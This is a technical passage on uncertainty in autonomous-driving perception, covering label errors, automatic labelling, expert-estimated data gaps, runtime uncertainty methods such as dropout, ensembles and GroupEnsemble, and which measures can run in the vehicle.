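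Adding annotators does not correct errors in the data they all see. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place in driving data sets, with the largest errors for fast-moving objects. Sensors record a moving object at slightly different times, and therefore in different positions. If a label is 2.5 metres off, a detector that locates the object perfectly will fail a 2-metre matching test.

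### How far automatic labelling has replaced people

By 2026, developers had automated much of this work. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company uses automatic labelling to categorise data from its fleet. It also uses a model called the Critic to search millions of miles a week for poor driving, and engineers concentrate on the most complex cases. *SteerVLA* (2026), a research driving model, learned from labels that software produced without human supervision.

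Other developers combine the two. *DriveFoundry* (2026), from November, describes a pipeline in which rules compute quantities such as motion, models label what they can handle reliably, and people review complex or ambiguous relations between objects. *Behind robotaxis* (Lee, 2026) reported in February that thousands of people were still helping to improve robotaxi AI.

Cost is the main argument for automation, but software can also be more accurate than people. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) uses a model that processes images and text to recognise a car's make and model, which indicate its dimensions. For partly hidden vehicles, this can give more accurate dimensions than people get from lidar data. Zhu, Wang and Feng (2026), in *Drones as Annotators*, combined ground-based lidar with a drone's view from above. Detectors trained on the resulting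 labels were competitive with those trained on manual labels when the test required only moderate overlap between predicted and reference boxes.

Software is much weaker at finding errors in existing labels. In their 2026 relabelling study, Penquitt and colleagues tested several methods on real errors. The best method took detections that matched no label and ranked them by confidence. On Cityscapes, it found 44 per cent of the label errors, and 28 per cent of the boxes it flagged were real errors. Reviewing every unmatched detection would find over 99 per cent of the errors, but a person would have to check about 67 boxes for each real error.

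These methods can find a missing label only where a detector proposes a box. In the 2025 experiment, up to 66 per cent of the label errors went unnoticed, mainly for this reason. The problem is worse when related models produce the labels and the detections, because an object that both miss will not appear as an error. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, its driving software would in effect be used to evaluate itself. Yet the Critic and the driving software share one underlying model, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), so they could share its weaknesses.

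Human review doesn't fully solve this, since reviewers tend to accept what software suggests. One expert told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators had trusted automatic labels too much and "rubber-stamped" them. In the 2026 relabelling study, suggesting a class raised the share of people who chose it by 6 percentage points on Cityscapes and by 17 points for kitchen objects in another data set. It didn't raise the share on KITTI. Developers can avoid the effect by asking people to label a random sample without seeing the automatic labels.

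### Tracing errors to causes

When a detector misses a pedestrian, the right fix depends on the cause. Czarnecki and Salay organise the possible causes using their perception triangle. Its corners are real-world situations, the sensor data they produce, and a concept such as "pedestrian". Perception goes from the situation to the concept in two steps. Sensors record data, then algorithms interpret it.

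A machine-learning system has two such triangles. During development, people interpret the recorded data by labelling it, and engineers train a model on their labels. In operation, the model interprets new data in place of the people. The table shows how developers can assess each of Czarnecki and Salay's seven sources of uncertainty, with hypothetical examples.

| Factor | Example for a missed pedestrian | How developers assess it | Also assess in operation? |
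|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the concept | Teams disagree about people pushing bicycles | Expert review, disagreement between labellers | No |
| Coverage of situations | The data contain few wheelchair users | Counts of labelled features, field tests | No |
| Difficulty of the scene | A van hides most of the person | Tests at different distances and levels of occlusion | Yes |
| Sensor properties | The camera is noisy at dusk | Sensitivity studies | Yes |
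| Labelling | Annotators overlooked similar people | Repeated labelling | No |
| Model | The network has learned misleading features | Confidence measures, then diagnosis | Yes |
| Match with the training data | A camera is out of alignment | Frequency of unfamiliar inputs | Yes |

The scene, the sensors and the match with the training data can change on any drive, and the model's uncertainty changes with each input. Good results during development therefore don't show what these four factors will be after release.

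The factors also affect one another. If the definition of "pedestrian" is vague, annotators label the same person differently, and developers are unsure which situations to record. Both problems then affect what the model learns. An analyst who looks only at the model may collect more data when the definition needs fixing.

An engineer can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time, such as brightening the image, or correcting the labels and retraining. Software can run these comparisons, but a person has to decide which causes are plausible enough to test. Abrecht and colleagues add that engineers cannot follow how a deep network reaches its output, so they depend mostly on statistical tests.

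### Looking for what the data omit

Developers can use software to count how often each labelled condition appears. With four kinds of weather, three light levels and five types of road user, there are 60 combinations, and the count can show that no recording includes a wheelchair user at night in rain. But it can't reveal a shortage of scooters if nobody has created a category for them. One expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues said that nobody can write explicit guidelines for unknown scenarios.

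Gansch and Adee include such gaps in a safety analysis by asking experts to estimate them. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and tables give the probabilities. Their example with cars, pedestrians and unknown objects has one arrow, from the true object to the perception system's output. The experts supply the possible objects, how common each is (60, 30 and 10 per cent), and the probability of each output for each object.

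The software multiplies and adds these numbers to calculate how often each output will occur. It can also infer the likely object from an output.

The experts assign 0.05 to "car/pedestrian" for cases where the output will be one of the two but they don't know which. Ordinary probability would force them to divide the 0.05, perhaps equally, without evidence for any division. Evidence theory, which Gansch and Adee combine with the network, lets the experts leave it undivided. For a real pedestrian, the chance of the output "pedestrian" is then a range, from 0.90 to 0.95.

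The range becomes wider when the calculation runs backwards. Suppose the system reports a pedestrian. In the worst case, the undivided probability for real pedestrians goes to "car", while that for cars and unknown objects goes to "pedestrian". In the best case, it is the other way round. The chance that the object really is a pedestrian then has these limits:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.90}{0.3 \times 0.90 + 0.6 \times 0.055 + 0.1 \times 0.2} \approx 0.84$$

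$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.005} \approx 0.99$$

This leaves out the 0.1 missing from the printed probabilities for unknown objects. More tests with labelled cars and pedestrians would narrow the range by showing how to divide the 0.05, but finding out how common unknown objects are requires a closer study of the roads where the vehicle will drive.

The result depends heavily on that last estimate. If the experts had put unknown objects at 5 per cent instead of 10, the calculated miss rate would be about 8 per cent of all objects instead of 11. With an estimate of 20 per cent, it would be about 18 per cent. An assessor should therefore ask for the result under several estimates.

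Larger networks also require more work from the experts. The example needs 12 probabilities for the outputs. Adding weather and light as causes, with three levels each, would raise this to 108. Gansch and Adee acknowledge that the number grows exponentially with the number of causes, although techniques exist to reduce the work.

### Accepting the remaining risk

Tests can put a plausible upper limit on a risk. If a system detects the pedestrian in all of 3,000 independent encounters, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 1 in 1,000, provided the encounters are representative of those on the road. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how often a miss would lead to a crash. It also depends on how much risk the decision-makers think others should bear, which the test data cannot settle.

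*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's release decision as an assessment of the risk that remains in a new deployment, based on twelve criteria. Waymo says no single metric can establish safety, so it combines qualitative and quantitative evidence (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy*, 2025). It also acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to make the case for deployment (Waymo, 2025).

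People still take part in the release decision despite automation. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) called for engineering and safety experts to weigh the results, and for delaying a change until engineers had dealt with any critical issues. Waymo's 2026 account still adds expert judgement to the automated evaluation. These are the company's own descriptions of its procedure, and they don't establish how good its decisions are. A company that approves its own release has a commercial interest in the outcome, so an outside assessor should check whether it set its acceptance criteria before it saw the test results.

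## Estimating uncertainty in the vehicle within its computing limits

Without labels, the vehicle's software has to estimate uncertainty from what the network computes, such as the spread of its scores, the disagreement between several predictions, or the distance between a new image and the training data. These estimates all take computing time. In the hypothetical vehicle, the six cameras deliver new images every 100 milliseconds, and one forward pass over all six takes 40 milliseconds.

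### Entropy from a single pass

Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its scores over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The entropy of the class scores is zero when one class has the whole score and highest when all classes have the same score, which gives 1 bit for two classes and about 1.58 bits for three. Scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.97 bits, while scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.37 bits. The simpler estimate, 1 minus the highest score, is 0.4 in both cases.

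Computing entropy takes a few multiplications per box and no extra pass, but it requires the scores for all classes, and detection software usually discards most of them. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, had to change the code of three detectors to keep all the scores. Two of them, YOLOv8x and RT-DETR, score each class independently instead of using softmax. For these two, Müller and colleagues computed a separate entropy for each class and averaged the results.

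Softmax entropy shows ambiguity between familiar classes well. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) tested it on segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. Entropy was high along the edges of objects, where the correct class is hard to tell. But in one image the network misclassified a large patch, and entropy was again high only at the edges.

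### Telling noise from lack of knowledge

Several predictions for the same object contain more information than one. Suppose software obtains *S* sets of scores for an object and averages them. The entropy of the average, called predictive entropy, then splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s) + I$$

The sum is the expected entropy, which is the average uncertainty of the individual predictions, and it estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder *I* is the mutual information, which is high when the predictions disagree, and it estimates epistemic uncertainty.

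The table shows four hypothetical objects with two possible classes, "pedestrian" and "other". Each has four predictions.

| Object | Scores for "pedestrian" | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in daylight | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Blurred shape at dusk | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person in a rare costume | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
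| Distant wheelchair user | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.16 |

The blurred shape and the costume have the same average score and the same predictive entropy. Only splitting the entropy shows that the predictions agree about the blur but disagree about the costume, so more training images might help with the costume but probably not with the blur. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) prefers mutual information to variance because a variance that depends only on the average score would be the same for both.

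Like the uncertainty-weighted error, mutual information does not detect mistakes on which all the predictions agree. If every prediction classified a scooter rider as a pedestrian with a score of 0.95, the numbers would be the same as for the person in daylight.

### Monte Carlo dropout and the cost of sampling

The usual way to get several predictions from one network is Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout is normally active only during training, but in this method engineers leave it on in the vehicle, and the software takes these steps:

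1. Run the network *S* times on the same images, with different parts switched off each time.
2. Group boxes from different passes if they overlap heavily and have the same class.
3. Average the scores and the box coordinates in each group.
4. Compute the entropies from the scores, and the variance of the coordinates.

The variance in a box's position across passes shows how certain that position is, which a class score does not. A detector may give a pedestrian partly hidden behind a van a high class score but place the hidden edge of the box differently in every pass.

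The time for all this is roughly

$$T \approx S \times F + c$$

where *F* is the time of one pass and *c* is the overhead for grouping and averaging. With ten passes of 40 milliseconds, the hypothetical vehicle needs 400 milliseconds plus overhead. It travels 5.6 metres in that time at 50 kilometres an hour, and the cameras deliver four more sets of images. Ten passes therefore cannot keep up. If the overhead is 5 milliseconds, two passes take 85 milliseconds and fit into the cycle, but only if the processor has almost nothing else to do.

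Published timings agree fairly well with the rule. In *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024) ran a plain segmentation network at 159 images a second on a data-centre graphics processor, or 6.3 milliseconds per image. With eight dropout samples, it ran at 19.6 images a second, or 51 milliseconds per image, almost exactly eight times as long. Mukhoti and colleagues (2021), using a different processor, measured 275 milliseconds for one pass and 1,577 for five, about 200 milliseconds more than five times the single pass.

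In *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020) reported that 10 to 50 passes were usual and considered the method infeasible for critical real-time systems. Faster processors have since shortened *F*, but detectors have also grown, and the computation required still rises in proportion to the number of passes.

Engineers can reduce the computing time by putting dropout only in the later layers. The earlier layers then give the same result every time, so they need to run only once. If they take 30 of the 40 milliseconds, ten samples take 30 + 10 × 10 = 130 milliseconds before overhead, and five take 80. The samples can then differ only in how the later layers process that shared result.

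Leaving dropout on can also require further training. Müller and colleagues inserted random layers into trained detectors and had to train them further, because too little extra training made the detectors fragile. They also tested stochastic depth, which skips whole blocks of layers at random. In their best configurations for YOLOv8x, stochastic depth had an expected calibration error of 0.035, compared with 0.060 for dropout, but its mean average precision (mAP, a measure of detection accuracy) was slightly lower, at 0.496 compared with 0.505. Like dropout, stochastic depth needs a full pass for every sample.

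### What fewer samples lose

Two or three samples may be enough for a vehicle, depending on what they are used for. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, from September 2025, used two dropout passes in its comparison because using up to 20 had not improved calibration in its tests. Müller and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 20 and found only a minor effect. But Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation*, found that both predictions and uncertainty estimates got worse with fewer samples.

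These results can be compatible, because calibration averages over many predictions and says little about rare disagreements. Suppose a pedestrian is so hard to recognise that one pass in five would classify the person as a signpost. If the passes are independent, the chance that none of them shows this is 0.8 raised to the number of passes:

| Passes | Chance of seeing no disagreement |
|---|---|
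| 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1% |

With two passes, the software would usually report full agreement about this pedestrian. An engineer who reduces the number of passes should therefore check difficult cases separately, even if average calibration stays the same.

### Deep ensembles, memory and energy

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, each trained separately from a different random starting point. Software runs all of them and compares their predictions the way it would compare dropout samples. Feng and colleagues report that five networks are usually enough. Running them one after another takes about as long as five dropout passes, or 200 milliseconds in the hypothetical vehicle.

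An ensemble needs a separate set of weights for each network, while dropout needs only one set. A detector with 43 million weights, stored in four bytes each, takes up about 170 megabytes, so five need about 860. If the processor's memory can't hold all the networks at once, software has to load them in turn, which is much slower. The five-network ensemble that Williams and colleagues tested processed 27.2 images a second with all its networks in memory, and 5.3 when only one fitted at a time.

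Sampling also uses more energy. If a processor draws 50 watts while computing, a 40-millisecond pass uses 2 joules and ten passes use 20. At ten cycles a second, average power would rise from 20 to 200 watts, and the work would occupy four such processors. Adding processors can get the passes done in time, but the vehicle still has to supply the power and remove the heat.

The evidence that ensembles are worth this much computation is mixed. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) compared the methods on a simple curve-fitting task with gaps in the training data. The ensemble gave higher uncertainty in the gaps, as it should, while dropout mostly did not. But dropout did better on road images when Williams and colleagues trained on Cityscapes and tested in London. They used predictive entropy to separate wrong pixels from right ones,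 and dropout had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the five-network ensemble.

When Williams and colleagues trained on a larger and more varied data set, the ensemble scored higher on images from rural Scotland, with 0.86 against 0.82, so the ranking of the methods depended on the training data. Mutual information was also not consistently better than predictive entropy. For networks trained on Cityscapes and tested in London, it did slightly better with dropout but worse with the ensemble.

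Klein also tested a design that needs less computation, in which ten small output layers share the rest of the network. An added term in the training objective makes their outputs differ on unfamiliar inputs, so that they do not all learn the same answer. On an ARM Cortex-A72, an embedded processor, this design took 7.94 milliseconds to process a batch of 128 small images, compared with 8.17 for a plain network and 81.69 for ten separate networks. It also recognised unfamiliar images slightly better than an ensemble of five networks.

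LeNet-5, the network in this test, classifies small images of handwritten digits and is much simpler than a driving detector. The saving in computation should carry over to a larger network, since the output layers are an even smaller part of it, but the quality of the uncertainty estimates may not. If the shared layers lose the detail that distinguishes a scooter rider from a pedestrian, none of the ten output layers can recover it.

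### GroupEnsemble

*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, March 2026), from Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, applies a similar idea to the DETR family, a modern type of object detector. In these detectors, an encoder converts the image into features, which are numbers that describe what is in each region. A decoder then turns a fixed set of learned "queries", each of which can pick out one object, into boxes with classes and scores.

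An existing training method, Group DETR, trains several groups of queries at once because this speeds up learning. Each group learns to detect all the objects by itself. After training, engineers normally keep one group and discard the others, although they detect about equally well. GroupEnsemble keeps all five and uses them as an ensemble:

1. The encoder processes the image once.
2. The decoder processes all five groups in parallel. A mask prevents queries in one group from exchanging information with those in another, so each group produces its own complete list of objects.
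3. Software sorts all the boxes by score and groups those that have the same class and overlap by at least 70 per cent of their combined area.
4. For each cluster of boxes, it computes an average box, the variance of the coordinates and a final score.

The final score is the highest score in the cluster, multiplied by the share of query groups that found the object:

$$c_m = \frac{\min(n_m, G)}{G} \times \max_i c_i$$

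Here *n* is the number of boxes in the cluster and *G* is the number of groups. If three of five groups find a pedestrian and the highest score is 0.8, the final score is 0.48. If only one group finds the pedestrian, with a score of 0.9, the final score is 0.18. The plain detector had a calibration error of 11.8 per cent. Without this scaling, taking the highest score increased the error to 13.4 per cent, while the scaled score reduced it to 10.4 per cent.

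Clustering can also combine boxes from different objects. Yang and colleagues found clusters with more boxes than there were groups, either because one group had detected an object twice or because two objects stood close together. In the second case, two pedestrians side by side could end up as one averaged box. Limiting each group to one box per cluster made the overall results slightly worse, so they did not use the limit.

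The detector was trained on 2,975 street images from Cityscapes and tested on 500 others. The PDQ score in the table covers both detection and uncertainty, and higher is better. It penalises the plain detector for giving no uncertainty for its boxes. The dropout version ran five samples through the decoder in parallel.

| Method | PDQ | Calibration error (%) | mAP | Decoder time (ms) | Weights (millions) |
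|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain detector | 9.4 | 11.8 | 37.8 | 10.7 | 43.2 |
| Dropout | 18.9 | 10.9 | 38.5 | 18.4 | 43.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 19.3 | 9.8 | 38.8 | 53.4 | 89.3 |
| GroupEnsemble | 18.8 | 10.4 | 38.7 | 18.4 | 43.5 |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 21.4 | 10.4 | 39.2 | 18.4 | 43.5 |

GroupEnsemble alone performs about as well as dropout and is no faster. The time saved comes from running the samples through the decoder in parallel, which works for both methods. Combining the two works better, giving a higher PDQ than the deep ensemble in about a third of the time. The deep ensemble still has the lowest calibration error. Its five members shared one encoder, so it had only about twice as many weights as the plain detector instead of five times as many.

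In artificial fog with 150 metres of visibility, the combination again had the highest PDQ, at 19.1 compared with 17.5 for the deep ensemble. But its calibration error was also higher than the deep ensemble's, at 14.0 per cent compared with 12.1. Detection accuracy fell by about a third for every method. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the combination and the deep ensemble had the same PDQ.

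Yang and colleagues also varied the number of groups. Going from one group to three raised PDQ from 9.4 to 17.5 and added 4.7 milliseconds. Going from five to nine raised it only from 18.8 to 19.7 and added 8.2 milliseconds. Much of the benefit comes from the first few groups, which are enough to give some measure of how uncertain a box is.

The times cover only the decoder and were measured on a workstation graphics processor, so they don't show how fast the whole detector would be in a vehicle. If the decoder took 10 of the 40 milliseconds in the hypothetical vehicle, and its time rose by the same factor of 1.7, a pass with five groups would take 47 milliseconds plus the time for clustering. That would fit into the cycle easily. An engineer would still have to measure the time on the vehicle's processor, which may have less capacity for parallel work.

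All five groups depend on the same encoder and learned from the same labels, so they can still agree on a wrong class.

### Why a network can be confident about something unfamiliar

As described earlier, softmax divides the whole score among known classes, so it cannot express "none of these". The network's features can also lead to a high score for an unfamiliar object. A network learns to keep the differences that help it separate its training classes and may discard the rest, so an unfamiliar object can end up with nearly the same features as a familiar one. Mukhoti and colleagues call this feature collapse. For example, a network that learned to recognise pedestrians by their upright shape might give a scooter rider the features of a typical pedestrian. Later layers would then have no information that could lower the score.

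Sampling does not reliably solve this. Müller and colleagues tested detectors with dropout and similar methods on images increasingly unlike the training photographs, from bad weather to drawings and tattoos. On the tattoos, RT-DETR's accuracy fell by 69 per cent, but its entropy rose only marginally. The entropy of Faster R-CNN, an older design, rose from 0.80 to 1.57.

Part of this contrast may come from the entropy formulas. Faster R-CNN's entropy covers all classes together, while RT-DETR's is an average over 80 separate classes. If RT-DETR were completely unsure about one class and certain about the other 79, its average entropy would be only 0.0125 bits. But the small change is still a problem for using this number as a warning.

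Feature-density methods look for unfamiliar inputs directly. Mukhoti and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train the network with a constraint that keeps different inputs apart in the features, to prevent feature collapse.
2. Run it once over the training data, and compute the average and the spread of the features for each class.
3. In operation, compute how common the new features *z* are under these distributions:

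$$p(z) = \sum_c p(z \mid c)\,p(c)$$

A low density means the training data contained little like this input, even if the softmax score is high. Softmax entropy from the same pass can still measure aleatoric uncertainty. The method took 264 milliseconds per image, compared with 275 for the plain network, so the extra step added no measurable time. For most thresholds, it also distinguished correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones better than dropout and an ensemble of three did.

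That test used everyday photographs similar to the training data. When Williams and colleagues trained on Cityscapes and tested in London, a feature-distance method with such a constraint scored 0.48 at separating correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones, no better than guessing, while plain softmax scored 0.72. Features learned on one set of roads may not describe another well enough for feature distances to be informative.

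Williams and colleagues improved on this by adding unlabelled images from the new area to the training. Their network receives two altered versions of the same image, for example with different colours, and learns to treat a pixel as uncertain if its class changes between them. In operation, it marks a pixel as uncertain if its features are too far from the typical features of every class. This reached 0.90 in London and ran at 183 images a second. Nobody had to label the new images, but a developer must collect them before the vehicle drives in that area.

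### Feature density on embedded hardware

de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, adapted a feature-density method to the Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer for vehicles and robots. The method, PixOOD, divides an image into small patches and compares the features of each patch with those of 19 known classes, such as road and building. For every class, it calculates what share of the training patches fit the class no better than the new patch does. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest of these shares. If a patch fits "road" better than 2 per cent of real road patches did, and fits every other class even less well, its score is 0.98.

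The first version took 234.7 milliseconds per image, or about four images a second. Scoring took most of that time and ran on the general-purpose processor, while the network ran on the graphics processor. Moving the scoring there too cut the time to 62.1 milliseconds. In the final version, engineers calculate the scores in advance for a grid of 200 by 200 possible values per class, so the vehicle only has to look them up. This change and software that compiles the network for the chip raised the speed to 75 images a second, or about 13 milliseconds per image.

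In the hypothetical vehicle, checking all six cameras at 13 milliseconds each would add about 80 milliseconds to the 40 it already needs, exceeding its 100-millisecond cycle. Checking only the front camera would bring the total to about 53 milliseconds.

The speed-up hardly changed the results, but the method is useful only if the vehicle has already located the road. On a test with small obstacles on the road, its average precision was 87.5 out of 100 when the test counted only pixels in the road area. It fell to 0.2 when de Martino and colleagues counted the whole image. To catch 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels in the whole image, the method would have to flag 70 per cent of the normal ones. These accuracy tests used larger images than the speed tests, so the accuracy and speed figures don't describe the same configuration.

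Compiling the network can also introduce errors. With 16-bit numbers, one operation gave almost meaningless results on the Jetson, although it worked on a desktop graphics processor. De Martino and colleagues replaced the operation before compiling. An uncertainty measure that worked in development therefore needs retesting on the chip and compiled software that the vehicle will use.

### Learning the uncertainty in advance

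A network can also learn to output its uncertainty directly. Feng and colleagues describe a common method for positions, in which the network has an extra output for the standard deviation σ and trains with the loss

$$L = \frac{(y-\hat\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2$$

If the network places a pedestrian 1 metre from the labelled position, the loss is 47.7 when σ is 0.1 metres, 0.5 when σ is 1 metre, and 2.3 when σ is 10 metres. The penalty is thus largest when σ is much smaller than the error, but it also grows when σ is too large. The method needs only one pass. The network mainly learns how large errors usually are in scenes like those it was trained on, so σ estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

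Distillation transfers the results of a slow method to a fast one. Engineers first train a "teacher", such as a dropout network that needs many passes, and then a "student" that imitates it in one. Shen and colleagues did this for segmentation:

1. For each training image, the teacher produces five different predictions.
2. The student learns to output an average and a variance for each class that match the teacher's predictions. It also learns from the ordinary labels.
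3. In operation, the student runs once. Software draws 50 samples from its output and converts them to scores, which takes little time because it repeats only the last step.

On street images, the teacher took 1.6 seconds for 50 passes, and the student took 0.078 seconds. The student had a lower calibration error (0.0022 compared with 0.0038) but ranked its errors slightly less well. For estimating distances in indoor images, the time fell from 0.73 to 0.016 seconds.

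The student learns uncertainty only from the teacher's outputs. The teacher is usually confident on the images it was trained on, so a student trained on the same images may become overconfident. Shen and colleagues therefore changed the brightness and colours of the student's training images. In a version of the student that also modelled noise, this lowered the calibration error from 0.0046, which was worse than the teacher's, to 0.0029.

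Another test left pedestrians and cyclists out of the training classes. Both networks gave higher uncertainty for these people than networks trained with those classes, and the difference was larger for the student. This is encouraging, but changed colours are a poor substitute for objects that nobody foresaw. Sampling now happens during development instead of in the vehicle, and the student's uncertainty is reliable only for conditions that developers covered then.

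### Objects without a score

Most of these methods attach uncertainty to a box, so they give no estimate when the detector outputs no box for a pedestrian. Sometimes the network produces a weak candidate box, but the confidence threshold removes it along with its score. In other cases the network produces no candidate near the person, so there is no score to recover.

Running the detector several times helps with some of these pedestrians. If the score exceeds the threshold in two passes out of ten, the person appears in the combined list, with high uncertainty. But combining the results can also remove people who were detected. With GroupEnsemble, a pedestrian whom only one of the five groups detects, with a score of 0.9, has a final score of 0.18. This is below the threshold of 0.3 that Yang and colleagues used when they computed PDQ.

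The threshold can also make an uncertainty measure look better than it is. In the tests by Müller and colleagues, the threshold affected the results much more than the number of samples did. Higher thresholds generally improved how well uncertainty separated correct detections from wrong ones, but the system found fewer objects overall.

Engineers can keep the weak candidates in a separate list, so that the vehicle can still slow down for a faint pedestrian. This list will be long, because most weak candidates are not real objects. Engineers can also use a method that scores every pixel, whether or not it falls inside a box. Williams and colleagues show an image of a horse on a road. Their network has no class for horses, so it cannot classify the animal correctly, but it marks most of the animal as uncertain. A vehicle could respond to that area without knowing what is in it. But a pedestrian's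 pixels will also look normal if they have the same features as the road behind them.

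## Choosing which measures run online and which stay offline

An engineer can decide where a measure belongs by asking five questions, in this order:

1. Does it need a label, or an event that happens after the vehicle must act? Then it is offline, and the vehicle can run at most an estimate of it.
2. Does it need a person's judgement on each case? Then it is offline too, unless people can make the judgement in advance and store the result.
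3. Does it finish before the vehicle must act? If not, it cannot affect that action, though it may be in time for a slower one.
4. Does it fit on the vehicle's computer beside the driving software? If not, it needs a cheaper version or a server.
5. Would its result change any action? If not, it should not take up computing time that the driving software could use.

Labels and people come first because no increase in computing power changes those two answers.

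### Labels, future events and people

Calibration error, negative log-likelihood and the rate of missed objects all compare an output with a label, so the vehicle cannot compute them, though it can estimate some. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) describes a second network that predicts the detector's mean average precision over a sliding window of recent images. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2020) proposes a prediction for every image, because accuracy changes with the conditions and one test set cannot represent them all. Engineers still have to test such predictions against labels. The first study's network uses the detector's internal features, so an object those features do not capture could mislead both that network and the detector.

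A measure that depends on a future event can still run online if the event comes before the result is needed. In the hypothetical vehicle, checking whether a box is still there three images later means waiting 300 milliseconds, which is short enough for some decisions.

Some questions need human judgement, such as whether someone standing on a scooter at a red light is a pedestrian. People cannot judge every image during a drive, but they can make some judgements once, before release. If safety engineers decide during the hazard analysis how severe each kind of error is, those severities can be stored as weights, and the vehicle's software only has to multiply by them.

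*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same idea to driving conditions. Its method learns when perception is reliable and expresses this as fuzzy rules, which have gradual limits instead of sharp ones. People can check the rules at design time, and the vehicle then uses them to monitor perception at runtime.

### Time and computing capacity

How long a measure may take depends on the situation. Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, calculate the time available before a vehicle must brake for a stationary obstacle:

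$$\tau = \frac{s}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

Here *s* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed and *a* the deceleration. At 50 kilometres an hour, with a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the vehicle has 1.0 seconds before it must start braking if a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, and 0.28 seconds at 20 metres. If the pedestrian is closer than about 16 metres, the result is negative and braking can no longer prevent the collision.

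Ten dropout passes take 400 milliseconds, so they would finish in time at 30 metres but not at 20. Even at 30 metres they fail the fourth question, because they can't process images as fast as the cameras produce them.

A measure must do both while other software is running. Sharma and colleagues found that delays on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer, jumped to 100 to 150 milliseconds under only a small additional load. Engineers should therefore time a measure with the complete driving software running.

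Measures that work on lists of objects instead of images can need much less computing power. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a program that checked 60 safety specifications during two hours of driving on public roads. It ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, low-cost computer, in the vehicle's trunk. It completed 612,000 cycles, or 85 a second, as fast as the sensor data arrived.

### Whether the result changes an action

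Some measures pass the first four questions but have no use in the vehicle. The average entropy over a whole drive, for example, is easy to compute, but it is only known when the drive ends, too late to affect any decision during that drive.

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an estimate that changes an action. A vehicle estimates how much grip the vehicle ahead has, because more grip lets that vehicle brake harder. If the estimate is too uncertain, the software assumes the highest possible grip and keeps a longer distance. With a good estimate, the following vehicle can drive closer.

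The benefit disappears if the estimate is almost never certain enough, because the software would then use the worst case nearly all the time and the vehicle would drive as it would without the estimate. Engineers can check this on recordings by replacing the uncertainty value with a constant and counting how many driving decisions change.

### Faster chips do not supply labels

Computing time and the need for people are separate obstacles to running a measure online. On a processor ten times as fast, ten dropout passes would take 40 milliseconds instead of 400 and could run in the vehicle. Expected calibration error would still have to stay offline, because it is already quick to compute and the slow part is getting labels from people.

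Automatic labelling reduces the human work but doesn't completely remove the obstacle. If a labelling model became fast enough to run in the vehicle, engineers would probably use it as the detector. The vehicle would then perceive better but still have no independent answer to compare its detections with.

An assessor should therefore ask why a measure is offline. If it takes too long to compute, the decision needs to be reviewed whenever the hardware changes. New hardware makes no difference if the measure needs labels or human judgement.

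### How researchers sort criticality metrics

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) sorts another family of measures in a similar way. It reviews 43 criticality metrics, which describe how dangerous a traffic situation is, and treats "run-time capability" as a yes-or-no property. A metric has this property if software can compute the metric from a live stream of data. Without a buffer, each computation must finish before the next data arrive.

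Time to collision can be calculated online because it predicts how long two road users will take to collide if they continue as they are. Post-encroachment time is the gap between one road user leaving a shared area, such as a crossing, and another entering it. If a cyclist leaves the crossing at 4.0 seconds and a car enters at 5.2, the value is 1.2 seconds, which can't be known until the car enters. *Post Encroachment Time (PET)*, a page on the review's companion website, Criticality Metrics, lists the measure's run-time capability as "No". A related metric can run online because it predicts both times from the current motion, but it is only as accurate as those predictions.

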